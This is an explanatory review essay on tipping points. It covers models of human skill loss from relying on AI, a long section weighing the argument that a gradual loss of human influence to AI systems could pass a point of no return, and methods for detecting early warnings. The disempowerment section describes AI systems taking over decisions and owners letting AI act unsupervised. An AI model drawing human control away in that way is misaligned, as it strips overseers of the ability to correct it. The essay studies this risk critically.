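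Going back to working alone is harder. Suppose everyone uses AI and has lost their skill, and one person, whom Lambiotte calls a holdout, stops using it. The holdout starts with no skill and becomes more attractive to copy as they improve with practice, but may return to AI at any time. Each person who copies the holdout also starts with no skill. The population goes back to working alone only if each holdout is copied by more than one other person, on average, before returning to AI. This happens if the holdout's average skill during the attempt is higher than the benefit of AI.

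A rough version of the calculation is short. If skill recovers at a rate λ and holdouts give up at a rate k, the average skill during an attempt is

λ/(λ + k)

In Lambiotte's default case, λ is 0.2 and k is about 0.5, which gives an estimate of 0.29. The exact value is higher, 0.32, because the least skilled holdouts give up soonest and the better ones practise for longer. If people reconsider their way of working about once a week, skills take about five weeks to adapt, but a typical holdout gives up after about two. The population therefore stays with AI until its benefit falls below 0.32, less than a third of what an expert could produce.

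Doubling the speed of relearning raises this return threshold to 0.49. The speed of forgetting does not change the threshold, because long-term users have lost their skill either way, but it does affect how easily the population tips into reliance. When the benefit is 0.6, the unstable state lies at 71 per cent adoption if people forget half as fast as they learn, and at 48 per cent if they forget twice as fast as they learn. Retraining could therefore raise the return threshold, while tools that slow forgetting would mainly make the population harder to tip.

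Where a population is heading depends on how skill is divided between AI users and people working alone, as well as on adoption and average skill. Lambiotte simulated populations that all began with 70 per cent adoption and an average skill of 0.6. Some returned entirely to working alone, and others ended up relying entirely on AI. Skill held by someone working alone had about three times as much influence on the outcome as the same amount held by an AI user, whose skill was fading.

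Much of the lock-in in this model depends on people comparing only current payoffs. At a benefit of 0.6, the model's equations imply that a person who stopped using AI would earn less for nearly five weeks and make up the loss after about 11, so anyone able to plan three months ahead would stop. At a benefit of 0.9, breaking even would take about 50 weeks, so it is more plausible that people would keep using AI. Some workers could not withstand even a short drop in output, but adding such limits to the model, or letting people plan ahead, would change the thresholds.

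### How a period of cheap AI could have a lasting effect

Lambiotte also studied what happens if AI becomes more attractive for a while, for example because companies sell it cheaply. In this version, people who reconsider their choice pick at random 2 per cent of the time, and the folds are at about 0.82 and 0.48. The benefit of AI starts at 0.6, where both states are stable, and few people use AI at first. The benefit then rises to 1.2 for a limited time and returns to 0.6.

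Lambiotte ran 20 simulations for each length of the cheap period. After 15 weeks, every population returned to low adoption. After 16 weeks, 30 per cent stayed at high adoption, and after 17 weeks, all of them did. They remained at high adoption 400 weeks after the benefit had returned to its old value. By then, working alone yielded less than it had before the cheap period, because people had lost their skill.

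Here the driver passes a fold only briefly. How long it can stay past the fold without locking the population into reliance on AI depends on how quickly AI use spreads from a small minority and how quickly skills fade. When skills faded at a quarter of the default speed, it took about 37 weeks of cheap AI to cause this lock-in.

The weeks are illustrative, because Lambiotte did not calibrate the model against data. The more general result is that a temporary subsidy can have a lasting effect even if everyone can see it end. A short trial can therefore look harmless, though the same policy would have a lasting effect if it continued for a few more weeks.

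### A claimed threshold at 85 per cent of expert ability

Park and colleagues make a bolder claim. They argue that human skill collapses once AI reaches about 85 per cent of expert ability, and that the collapse is practically irreversible. Their equation for skill is

dH/dt = α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

H is human skill, D is the share of work that people delegate to AI, and α and β are the speeds of learning and forgetting. In the models of Frigerio and Lambiotte, people relearn fastest when they have no skill. But here, because of the factor H + 0.01, people who have lost nearly all their skill regain it extremely slowly even if they stop using AI.

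In a second equation, delegation grows when AI is better than people and when others are also delegating. Together, the equations make complete dependence stable however weak the AI is. There is no return threshold, just as no cut in pollution could restore the lake with very strong recycling. This irreversibility depends entirely on how Park and colleagues chose to model learning and social pressure.

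In the equations, the skilled state lasts until AI fully matches human experts, so the figure of 0.85 is not a fold either. It comes from simulations of 100 people, in which chance events could tip the population earlier. Average skill was above 0.80 when AI ability was below 0.80, but only 0.59 at an ability of 0.85 and 0.16 at 0.90. Park and colleagues took the steepest part of this decline as the threshold, which ranged from about 0.82 to 0.92 under other settings. The threshold probably also depends on the length of the simulations, because noise has more chances to cause a shift in a longer run.

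To compare this with real AI, Park and colleagues divided AI scores by expert scores on four tests, covering general knowledge, programming, medicine and law. GPT-4's ratio was 0.86 in March 2023. A lower estimate of its disputed law exam score reduces this to 0.83, so whether it had passed the supposed threshold depends on one exam. The newest model in the comparison, from April 2025, scored 0.96. Scores on each test cannot exceed 1, so the measure hardly registers any progress since then. It is also weak evidence of how well AI does the longer jobs that people now delegate.

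The main empirical test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. With three parameters, the model accounts for about 95 per cent of the variation in 102 scores. But Park and colleagues measured delegation by each country's internet adoption, and in this fit a loss of skill could not lead to more delegation. Because the fit leaves out this reinforcing feedback, it cannot show that the feedback produces two stable states.

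It is also weak evidence that technology caused the decline. Park and colleagues point out that scores in OECD countries were already falling before the COVID-19 pandemic, but 17 of the 28 points by which the average fell were lost between 2018 and 2022. The data also end in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released, so they contain almost no information about generative AI.

Park and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that current evidence supports the model's decay rates "but not its structural predictions (bistability, critical thresholds)". Even the decay rates for particular fields are uncertain, because each comes from a single measurement, such as the 17 per cent in the study by Bastani and colleagues. The model was bound to fit these measurements because it has one adjustable rate for each.

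In the simulations, a policy requiring people to do 20 per cent of their tasks without AI raised skill by 92 per cent, from about 0.16 to 0.31 on a scale where 1 is full skill, so skill was still less than a third of its full level.

### An experiment that could reveal hysteresis

Krakauer models a single person using a tool, with the tool's availability, from 0 to 1, as the driver. The person becomes much more willing to hand over work once their competence drops below a certain level. This sharp change and the loss of skill through disuse together produce two folds. A well-trained user's competence collapses when availability rises above about 0.87 and returns only when availability falls below about 0.38.

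Between these values, a person who learned arithmetic before getting a calculator can stay competent, while someone who had the calculator first may never become competent, even if both now use it equally often. Krakauer adds that the tool must be transparent, meaning its users can work out how it does the task. In the model, a sufficiently opaque tool erodes experts' competence too.

Krakauer rates the existing evidence for two stable states as moderate and indirect, and proposes a direct test. Researchers would gradually make a tool more available to a group of people and then less available, measuring throughout what the group can do without it. If there is hysteresis, the group should be less competent at a given level of availability when availability is falling than when it was rising.

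The result of such an experiment would depend heavily on its speed. In one of Lambiotte's simulations, the folds were 0.34 apart. When the benefit of AI rose over about two years and later fell at the same speed, adoption passed 50 per cent at a benefit of 1.11 on the way up and 0.19 on the way down, a gap of 0.92. Most of that gap arose because adoption lagged behind the change in benefit. An experiment lasting a few months could therefore find a large gap even if there were only one stable state.

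A safer design would start some people with high AI availability and others with low, move them all to the same middle level, and keep them there until their competence stopped changing. A lasting difference in competence between the two sets of people would be good evidence of two stable states. The experiment might permanently damage the skill being tested, so researchers would probably have to use an unimportant, newly taught one. They would also need to study groups, since the lock-in that Frigerio and Lambiotte describe depends on people copying one another. Krakauer suggests another test, in which two groups follow the same lessons but one gets the tool before learning the skill and the other gets it afterwards.

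Finding no hysteresis would not necessarily be reassuring. In Krakauer's model, the two folds merge if competence takes enough effort to acquire and maintain. Competence then declines smoothly as the tool becomes more available, but it is also lower at every level of availability.

### Shared knowledge in the wider economy

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models knowledge that a community shares. To invest well, for example, people need general knowledge of shares and bonds, and specific knowledge of their own situation, such as when they will need the money. Studying investment teaches them both kinds, and some of the general knowledge spreads to others.

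A client has much less reason to study when an AI adviser already accounts for their situation. The client makes a better decision today but adds less to the community's knowledge. Later decisions depend on that knowledge, and so does AI, which is trained on what people have produced. Clients have little reason to consider this loss, because most of it falls on other people.

If people cut their learning sharply when AI gives them good advice, the economy can have two stable states, one with plenty of general knowledge and one with none. As AI advice becomes more accurate, a smaller loss of knowledge is enough to make the economy collapse into the state with none. Beyond a critical accuracy, the high-knowledge state disappears. Better ways of sharing what people learn make collapse less likely. If AI can also create some knowledge without human help, the low state still exists but retains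 some general knowledge.

Getting out of the low state would take more than returning AI to its earlier accuracy. The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, describes a temporary moratorium on such AI until public knowledge recovers past the tipping point, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. Such a cap would be hard to justify on current evidence. Acemoglu and colleagues cite falling activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, as people turned to AI. This supports the idea that people share less, but it does not show that programmers collectively know less.

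In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that everyone in the model is alike and that generations do not overlap, so older people cannot pass on what they know. Robbins argues that changing these assumptions would change the main results on stability. This is plausible because individual differences weakened the hysteresis in the model by Frigerio and colleagues.

An economic model can have a threshold without having two stable states. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, define a point at which income from machines and AI can pay for further automation without any savings from workers. Passing that point could matter a great deal to workers, but this doesn't imply that the economy would resist going back.

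### Which assumptions create the second stable state

Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, shows how much can depend on a single assumption. Adaptive capacity, z, is the ability of workers, firms or an economy to explore new approaches when conditions change. Exploring maintains it, and AI that supplies ready answers reduces exploring. In the model, the rate at which people rebuild capacity is proportional to

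z^γ × (1 − z)

A temporary period of heavy AI use can leave the economy stuck at low capacity if γ is greater than 1, because capacity then becomes disproportionately hard to rebuild when little of it is left. If γ is between 0 and 1, even a small remnant regrows quickly, so capacity recovers once AI use falls. Battu argues for a value above 1 because people rebuild skills more easily when mentors and established routines are still around. The argument is reasonable, but it does not rest on a measurement of γ.

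Even with γ above 1, the trap may be hard to fall into. With Battu's illustrative setting of γ = 2 and his other illustrative values, capacity recovers after AI use stops unless it has dropped below about 5 per cent of its maximum. The whole effect reverses if AI helps people explore, for example by suggesting competing explanations for them to test.

Espinal Maya (2026), in *From Automation to Augmentation*, derives two stable states for firms from a different feedback. Firms gain more from organising work around people if their staff have the skills to use AI well. A firm with few such staff therefore has little reason to do so and can remain in an "automation trap".

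| Model | What keeps reliance high | What removes or weakens the trap |
|---|---|---|
| Frigerio and colleagues | People compare current payoffs, and lost skill makes working alone pay less | Strong crowding, infrequent switching, or AI that preserves enough skill |
| Lambiotte | People who stop using AI give up before they have relearned | Faster relearning narrows it; infrequent switching removes it if combined with enough crowding or random switching |
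| Park and colleagues | People with little skill relearn very slowly, and others' delegation encourages their own | Regular practice without AI raises skill, but the dependent state remains |
| Krakauer | People hand over much more work once their competence is low | High costs of competence remove it, but also lower competence |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | People ignore the value of their learning to others | Learning that responds little to AI, or better sharing of knowledge |
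| Battu | Capacity is harder to rebuild when little is left | Easier rebuilding, or AI that encourages exploration |

Agreement between the models is weaker support than it may seem. Frigerio and Lambiotte derived the same condition for two stable states in one limiting case, but they started from nearly the same equations. All the models assume some feedback that makes reliance grow once people have lost skill or knowledge, so they can show the consequences of that feedback but not its strength.

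These models also treat AI quality as fixed or vary it from outside the model. If AI keeps improving and stays above the upper fold, only the high-reliance state exists, and people may not want to leave it. The return threshold matters if AI later gets worse or more expensive, or if people want their skills back for reasons the payoffs leave out.

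## The argument that gradual loss of human influence has a point of no return

The models of skill loss concern people who hand over a task and cannot easily take it back. On a larger scale, people could hand over their influence on the economy, culture and government. Two papers have shaped the debate about whether they could get it back.

### Small harms and a final trigger

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or an unrecoverable decline. In the "decisive" version, a superintelligent system causes a sudden catastrophe. In the "accumulative" version, many smaller disruptions wear down society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

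An imagined scenario set in 2040 shows how the harms might combine. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, hackers break in through household devices, governments watch almost everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments with crises at home cannot organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

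In the picture of the ball in the valley, the small harms lower the hill and the cyberattack pushes the ball over it. Kasirzadeh cites research on tipping points by Scheffer, Lenton and others, and sketches a graph in which disruption builds up unevenly, with partial recoveries, until it passes a "critical threshold". The graph's time axis has no units. In a footnote, Kasirzadeh suggests ways of setting such a threshold, including historical precedent and expert consensus, but the paper does not estimate one. It also leaves open which warning signs would appear beforehand, and calls for dynamic models tested against historical data.

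Until someone builds such models, the hypothesis is hard to test, because anyone can explain a crisis that society survives by saying that the threshold had not been reached. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that the accumulative view is too complex to be useful by arguing that the complexity is realistic and should guide monitoring. This is a good reason to study how the harms interact, but it is not evidence that a threshold exists.

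Another objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a local crisis can become a global one, as COVID-19 did. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but it is weak evidence that a collapse would be irreversible, since world output was back above its pre-pandemic level by 2021.

### A loss without a collapse

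Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence without a breakdown, staying healthy and well off while AI systems made more and more of the decisions. They call this relative disempowerment and compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures remain marginal within modern states. In the worse case, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities because AI systems can use land and energy more profitably.

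Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on the economy, culture and the state to keep one another in check only moves the loss of human influence from one to another. If automation takes people's wages, for example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on the government's payments, and the government would no longer depend on their taxes, so they would have less power over it just when they needed more. The loss could become effectively irreversible because people would have to repair each institution with the help of others that were also slipping out of their control.

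Neither paper sets out its argument in the form that the theory of critical transitions requires. To get from slow AI adoption to a hidden point of no return takes roughly five premises:

1. The pressure that AI puts on human influence grows slowly.
2. People have influence largely because firms and governments need them.
3. As people lose influence, the feedbacks that deepen the loss come to outweigh those that correct it.
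4. After that, no realistic change in conditions would restore what people had.
5. People do not notice in time.

### How slow "gradual" is

The driver is the use of AI in place of people, which depends on how good and how cheap AI is. A system approaches a fold in the textbook way only if its driver changes slowly enough for the system to keep adjusting, but "gradual" can mean a few years in this debate. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi, who largely agrees with Kulveit and colleagues, cites a summary by Benjamin Todd that gives a timescale of perhaps 5 to 10 years for the process. Many countries would hold only one or two general elections in that time, and Zvi thinks the point of no return could come sooner.

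At that speed, the better comparison may be rate-induced tipping, in which a system fails because conditions change faster than it can adapt. Societies would have less time to respond, but the remedy might be easier, since slowing AI adoption could be enough without reversing it.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 presentation on work with Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to take decades. Their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, distinguishes deployment, when a company makes a tool available, from diffusion, when people change how they work. Almost a year after ChatGPT got "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of users used them on any given day. This is good evidence that access does not guarantee use. But the newsletter adds that use rose dramatically with GPT-5, which chose the model automatically,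 so a company can sometimes remove a barrier to diffusion by changing a default.

The speed of adoption also varies by sector. A software firm can adopt a new tool in weeks, while air traffic control in the United States still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology. The first premise may therefore hold for only some institutions.

### Whether influence depends on being useful

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments need people for several reasons, including to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and police officers. Because soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, a ruler cannot mistreat the groups they come from too badly. Automated surveillance and weapons would weaken that restraint.

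The argument's main historical example is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue. According to rentier state theory, a government that does not tax its citizens faces fewer demands from them and can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Political scientists dispute how well this holds. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked countries over long periods, some from 1800, and found no general tendency for growing oil and mineral income to make governments more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that an effect appears after the 1970s, when many governments took over oil profits that had mostly gone to foreign companies.

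Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Oil money may do more to keep existing autocrats in power than to turn democracies into autocracies, which would make oil states a less alarming example for democracies that adopt AI. But Norway still taxes its workers and needs them. No country has yet tried to run without human labour, so oil states provide only limited evidence of what would happen.

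Usefulness and influence also do not always go together in ordinary cases. The Gulf economies depend heavily on migrant workers, who have almost no say in politics, so being needed is not enough to give people influence. Most British pensioners do not work, yet governments compete for their votes. This second counterexample is weaker than it looks, because pensioners' votes count only as long as elections are upheld by officials, judges and police officers, whom the state still needs.

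Zvi doubts that the link between taxes and representation matters much. He thinks ordinary people's leverage comes from what they could do if pushed too far, such as strike or rebel. Agustina Paglayan, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, makes a related argument that many public school systems began with rulers who feared mass violence and wanted to teach obedience. If governments invest in people partly out of fear, an automated police force could weaken that motive even if taxes stayed the same.

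People might also keep their influence by owning the AI systems. Zvi reads the economist Tyler Cowen as assuming that owners will control their AIs. He answers that owners who let AI act on its own will outcompete those who supervise it. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

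Even if owners do keep control, most people might not. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explores a future in which AI that matches human abilities concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. Carvalho calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but very damaging outcome, whereas Zvi regards gradual disempowerment as the default outcome if nothing worse happens first. The second premise is plausible in its weak form, that people's usefulness is one of several supports for their influence, but the evidence does not show that the other supports would fail without it.

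### When losses outrun corrections

The argument depends most on the third premise, because without it there is no fold. Some of the reinforcing feedbacks are easy to see. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people who expect AI to take over an occupation have less reason to train for it. Employers then find fewer skilled applicants and automate sooner. Companies that profit from automation can also lobby against limits on it.

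Other feedbacks dampen the loss of human influence. Doctors who let a chatbot make their decisions risk malpractice claims and the loss of their licence. Workers who lose their jobs can vote for parties that promise to protect the remaining jobs. As machine-made goods become cheap, people may spend more on things they want from other people, such as childcare or live music. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, Kishtainy (2025) argues that governments now have tools for steering technology that they lacked in the early nineteenth century, though using them takes political will.

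The tobacco industry shows both kinds of feedback. Kulveit and colleagues cite its decades of lobbying and advertising as a case of economic power influencing both politics and culture. Yet doctors, courts and legislators eventually responded, and the share of American adults who smoke has fallen from about 42 per cent in 1965 to less than 15 per cent. Millions of people died while this correction was taking effect.

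An example with invented numbers shows what the third premise adds. Let the loss of human influence run from 0 to 100, and call the part that AI adoption causes directly the push. Suppose that every unit already lost leads to 1.2 units of loss in the next round, as firms and officials pay people less attention, but that strikes, lawsuits and new laws win back 0.7. The net effect is 0.5:

next loss = push + 0.5 × loss

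The loss settles at twice the push, and if the push halves, so does the loss. Now suppose that people need influence to correct anything, so that the 0.7 shrinks by 0.01 for each unit lost:

next loss = push + 0.5 × loss + 0.01 × loss²

| Push | Final loss if corrections keep their strength | Final loss if corrections weaken |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 8 | 10 |
| 6 | 12 | 20 |
| 7 | 14 | 100 |

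With weakening corrections, a fold occurs at a push of 6.25. At a push of 7, the loss takes 29 rounds to pass 50. It grows by less than one unit per round for 12 of those rounds, so people could easily think it was levelling off. They have no influence left three rounds after the loss passes 50.

Once the loss passes 50, it keeps growing even if the pressure drops to zero. In this example, the point of no return is therefore a level of loss, while the fold is a level of pressure. People may reach the point of no return long after the pressure passes the fold, and until they do, removing the pressure would still stop the loss from growing.

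Whether the loss can be reversed depends on how fast corrections weaken. If the rate were 0.005 instead of 0.01, the fold would move to 12.5, and removing the push would reverse any loss short of a total one. Nobody has measured anything like this rate for a real society. People can still correct the effects of AI today, but this is only mildly reassuring because corrections work well at first in both columns of the table.

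It would help to know which corrections depend on the influence that people could lose. Strikes clearly do, because they put little pressure on an employer who can replace the workers with machines. Demand for human services does too, because customers need money to pay for them. Court rulings and elections depend less directly on people's economic value, so it is especially important to know whether they would remain effective if that value declined.

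### Whether people could undo the loss

Managers of a murky lake can cut the inflow of nutrients. The equivalent for AI would be to make it less capable or less available, which would be hard because the basic techniques are widely known. Restoring human influence would probably require changing the feedbacks or the state itself, much as removing fish can clear a lake without lowering its nutrient level.

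The return threshold is therefore a poor guide to what people could achieve. In the example above, a loss of 60 keeps growing even after the push ends. If a new law restored 0.2 of the lost correcting strength, the loss would start to shrink. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) reaches a similar result for lost skills, which people in its model can recover by investing directly in their abilities or through a temporary change that makes rebuilding easier. Park and colleagues suggest preparing with regular "fire drills" in which people work without AI, as armed forces train to operate with failed equipment.

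*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold" beyond which rebuilding human expertise would cost so much more than continuing to use AI that institutions would rationally refuse to do it. The threshold depends on what institutions are willing to do, and it moves with the pace of AI progress and how much they have already delegated. The paper leaves the question of where the threshold lies to future research.

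It also warns that some safeguards could backfire. If a government keeps a public register of objections to automated decisions, people may trust the system more even if the objections change nothing, and officials can then delegate more decisions to it. Zvi expects that where the law requires a human decision, many people will sign whatever an AI has decided.

Kulveit and colleagues propose limits on AI influence, including mandatory human oversight and taxes on AI revenue, but regard them mostly as stopgaps. The more a rule costs a firm, the more reason the firm has to get around it. They consider intervention possible now, but say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the gradual loss of human influence.

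The history of government powers has examples on both sides. The United States once restricted the export of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some, but court rulings and executive action later undid the restrictions. The surveillance powers that grew in response to dynamite terrorism did not shrink back in the same way. The fourth premise is most convincing where the people who would have to reverse a change have lost the power to do so, so it depends heavily on the third.

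### Getting used to each step

In 1995 the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described "shifting baseline syndrome". Each generation of fisheries scientists treats the stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measures losses from there. When the next generation takes over, the stocks are smaller, so its baseline is lower. Pauly mentions a colleague's grandfather who was annoyed in the 1920s by bluefin tuna getting caught in his mackerel nets off Denmark. By the 1990s, few scientists would have thought of tuna as belonging there.

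Baselines can also shift within a few years. In 2019 Frances Moore and colleagues compared local temperatures in the United States with more than two billion Twitter posts. People posted a lot about unusual temperatures at first, but less as they recurred in later years. Their idea of normal weather seemed to be based on what they had experienced about two to eight years earlier. Posts made during those temperatures remained just as negative in mood, which suggests that people remarked on the weather less without becoming more comfortable with it.

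If people judge AI in the same way, a change spread over twenty years could seem small at every point. Someone who starts work in 2035 may never have known a firm where people chose whom to hire. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that harms from everyday AI use attract less attention than a possible catastrophe because no single event clearly crosses a line. The paper offers its scenario as an illustration and doesn't claim that AI systems generally develop this way.

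The comparison with weather is limited because people have to keep deciding whether to use AI, whereas nobody decides whether to have a hot summer. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology observes that each new tool now reaches everyone at once, so not using it has become an active choice, and adoption feels like a tsunami even where it is slow. People are unlikely to overlook the spread of AI, but they could more easily overlook a loss of influence, because a person who can get a full report from one short instruction may feel more powerful than before.

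Records can correct a shifting baseline. Pauly wanted scientists to use old accounts of catches, and Kulveit and colleagues want to measure human influence directly. Asking people how they feel may also help, since in the Twitter results people's mood kept responding to conditions they no longer mentioned. So the fifth premise describes a real tendency, but societies can counteract it. It also matters less than the other premises, because the outcome would be the same if people noticed the loss but could no longer act on it.

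### The case that AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the best-known sceptical view in an April 2025 essay and restate its core argument in AI as Normal Technology. By "normal" they mean that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, with large effects that people can shape. They argue that a long chain of causes connects a new AI ability to its effects on society. Someone has to build a useful product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws often have to change. Benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, so societies have many chances to intervene, even if AI starts to improve itself.

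They do not expect those interventions to rest on accurate forecasts, and instead recommend resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt. They first proposed this mainly for catastrophic risks, but later wrote that they should have been clearer about its role for more diffuse ones. The early internet is one of their examples. Computer worms caused billions of dollars of damage, which provoked a damping feedback of better software, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws, with no general restriction on computers.

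The argument for a point of no return assumes a slow driver, like the gradual buildup of phosphorus in Lake Veluwe, so the slow diffusion of AI alone does not refute it. The many points of leverage are a better objection, because they suggest that corrections could remain strong as AI spreads. But each one helps only if somebody has both the power and a reason to use it, and Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and states to have strong reasons not to.

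Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of their case. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, agrees that AI is affecting the labour market slowly, citing average growth and unemployment below 5 per cent, but considers AI abnormal because of risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. *AI is not normal technology* also accepts that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical fields, but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate how far it could change what it means to be human. A slow start is compatible with either view, just as a lake's early years give little evidence of whether it has a fold.

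In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan answered Thompson by warning that strict control of AI models would need ever wider government powers, because open models are only months behind the best ones. Kulveit and colleagues similarly worry about states that take charge of the economy or culture to protect people. Both concerns are reasons against giving a government sweeping powers to avoid a threshold that nobody has located.

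Kapoor and Narayanan describe a society that can correct its course, but this resilience requires many agencies to cooperate, pass laws and spend money. They concede that the American government's record on this is underwhelming, which weakens their reply because that government is one of the most important.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, a claim researchers can test directly. If it did, that would count against their view of what AI can do. But they say their thesis rests on barriers outside the technology, so fast progress alone should not refute it. They accept that the whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

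### If corrections keep pace

If the third premise is false, and people's ability to correct AI's effects stays strong as they lose influence, there is no fold and the loss stays in proportion to the pressure. The loss could still be severe, and people could lose their jobs or their say in public life. In the example with constant corrections, a push of 30 reduces people's influence by 60 per cent.

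The difference is that easing the pressure would help at any stage. If the push of 7 in that example fell to zero, the loss of 14 would halve each round and be below 2 after three rounds. If a round were a four-year election cycle, that recovery would take 12 years, which is slow but within a working life. A government could also learn by trial and error, tightening a rule that proved too weak, without needing to know in advance where a threshold lay.

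Some losses would still be permanent for other reasons. Retraining may come too late for a worker who loses a career at 55, and a craft can be lost when its last practitioner dies. Corrections that had kept pace so far might also weaken later. A society in this position would have more time than the argument for a point of no return implies, but it would keep that time only by protecting the courts, elections and other institutions through which people make corrections.

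## Critical slowing down as a warning signal

Recovery slows near a fold, and people can watch for this "critical slowing down" before a lake visibly changes. According to Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, the idea comes from the physics of magnets near the temperature at which they lose their magnetism. Ecologists adopted it in the 1980s, and since the 2000s researchers have searched ordinary records for statistical signs of it.

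### Why recovery slows near a fold

Recovery slows because the valley flattens as a fold approaches, which weakens the force that returns the ball to the bottom. The cubic model, dx/dt = h + x − x³, shows by how much. Suppose a disturbance moves the system a small distance y away from its resting state x. At the resting state the three terms add up to zero, and the terms in y² and y³ are small enough to ignore, which leaves

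dy/dt = −(3x² − 1)y

The distance y therefore shrinks exponentially at the recovery rate r = 3x² − 1. When h is 0, the system rests at x = −1 and r is 2, so any small disturbance halves in about 0.35 units of time. At the fold, x is −0.577 and r is zero.

Most of the relative slowing happens near the fold. As h rises from 0 to 0.3, more than three quarters of the way to the fold, the recovery rate r falls from 2 to about 0.86. It then falls to 0.19 by the time h reaches 0.38. Close to the fold, r is proportional to the square root of the driver's remaining distance from it, so r halves when that distance shrinks to a quarter of its previous value.

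### How slow recovery shows up in a record

Researchers can seldom disturb a lake on purpose and time its recovery, but weather and other chance events disturb it constantly. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, start from the simplest system of this kind:

dy = −ry dt + s dW

The first term pulls y back to zero at the recovery rate r. The second adds random noise of strength s, with dW standing for a stream of small, independent shocks. Over a sampling interval d, recovery multiplies y by exp(−rd) and new shocks add to what is left:

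next y = exp(−rd) × present y + new shocks

The new shocks are independent of the present value, so the correlation between each observation and the one before it, known as the lag-1 autocorrelation, is exp(−rd).

The variance V, which measures how widely y fluctuates, follows from a balance. In a short time dt, the shocks add s² dt to the variance, while recovery removes 2rV dt. The two are equal when

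V = s²/(2r)

With yearly data, when r falls from 1 to 0.1, the autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.90 and the variance increases tenfold. The next table applies the formulas to the cubic model, with one observation per unit of time and constant noise.

| Driver h | Recovery rate r | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Variance relative to h = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.14 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.68 | 0.19 | 1.2 |
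| 0.2 | 1.32 | 0.27 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 2.3 |
| 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 10.5 |

The large rise in the last row appears only if the noise is very weak. If noise typically moves x by 0.07 when h is 0, as in the earlier example of noise-induced tipping, the average wait for a shift falls to about 100 units of time at h = 0.3. A slowly driven system would probably shift by around h = 0.3, before its variance had much more than doubled.

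The sampling interval also has to be comparable to the time the system takes to recover. If r falls from 1 to 0.1 per year, the autocorrelation of daily data rises only from 0.997 to 0.9997, and that of data taken every 20 years rises from almost zero to 0.14. Variance depends on s as well as r, so it also rises if the shocks get stronger while recovery stays as fast as before. Researchers therefore usually look for a rise in both autocorrelation and variance.

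### The analysis step by step

In *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012) set out the usual procedure and tried it on simulated data. Their model describes a stock of plants under grazing, with a fold at a grazing rate of about 2.6. They raised the grazing rate steadily over 1,000 time steps, and the stock collapsed at about step 970.

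The researchers first cut the record off just before the collapse, since the jump itself would inflate the variance. Someone monitoring a system in real time doesn't know when the collapse will come. Filling gaps by interpolation makes neighbouring values more alike, which can create autocorrelation. Choosing which records to study can also create a false signal. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes warn that records picked because they ended in a shift may show rising indicators by chance, since an unusual run of large fluctuations may have helped to cause the shift.

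The next step is to remove any long-term trend or seasonal cycle. In a record that rises steadily, neighbouring values resemble each other however fast the system recovers. Dakos and colleagues subtracted a smoothed version of the series and analysed what was left. If the smoothing is too broad, part of the trend remains and can look like slowing. Subtracting a curve that is smoothed too narrowly also removes the slow fluctuations that carry the signal. With narrow smoothing, some of the upward trends in their simulated data turned into downward ones.

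This kind of smoothing usually uses later observations, which aren't available in real time. *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave* instead averaged only the data up to each point in time, and repeated the analysis with many window lengths.

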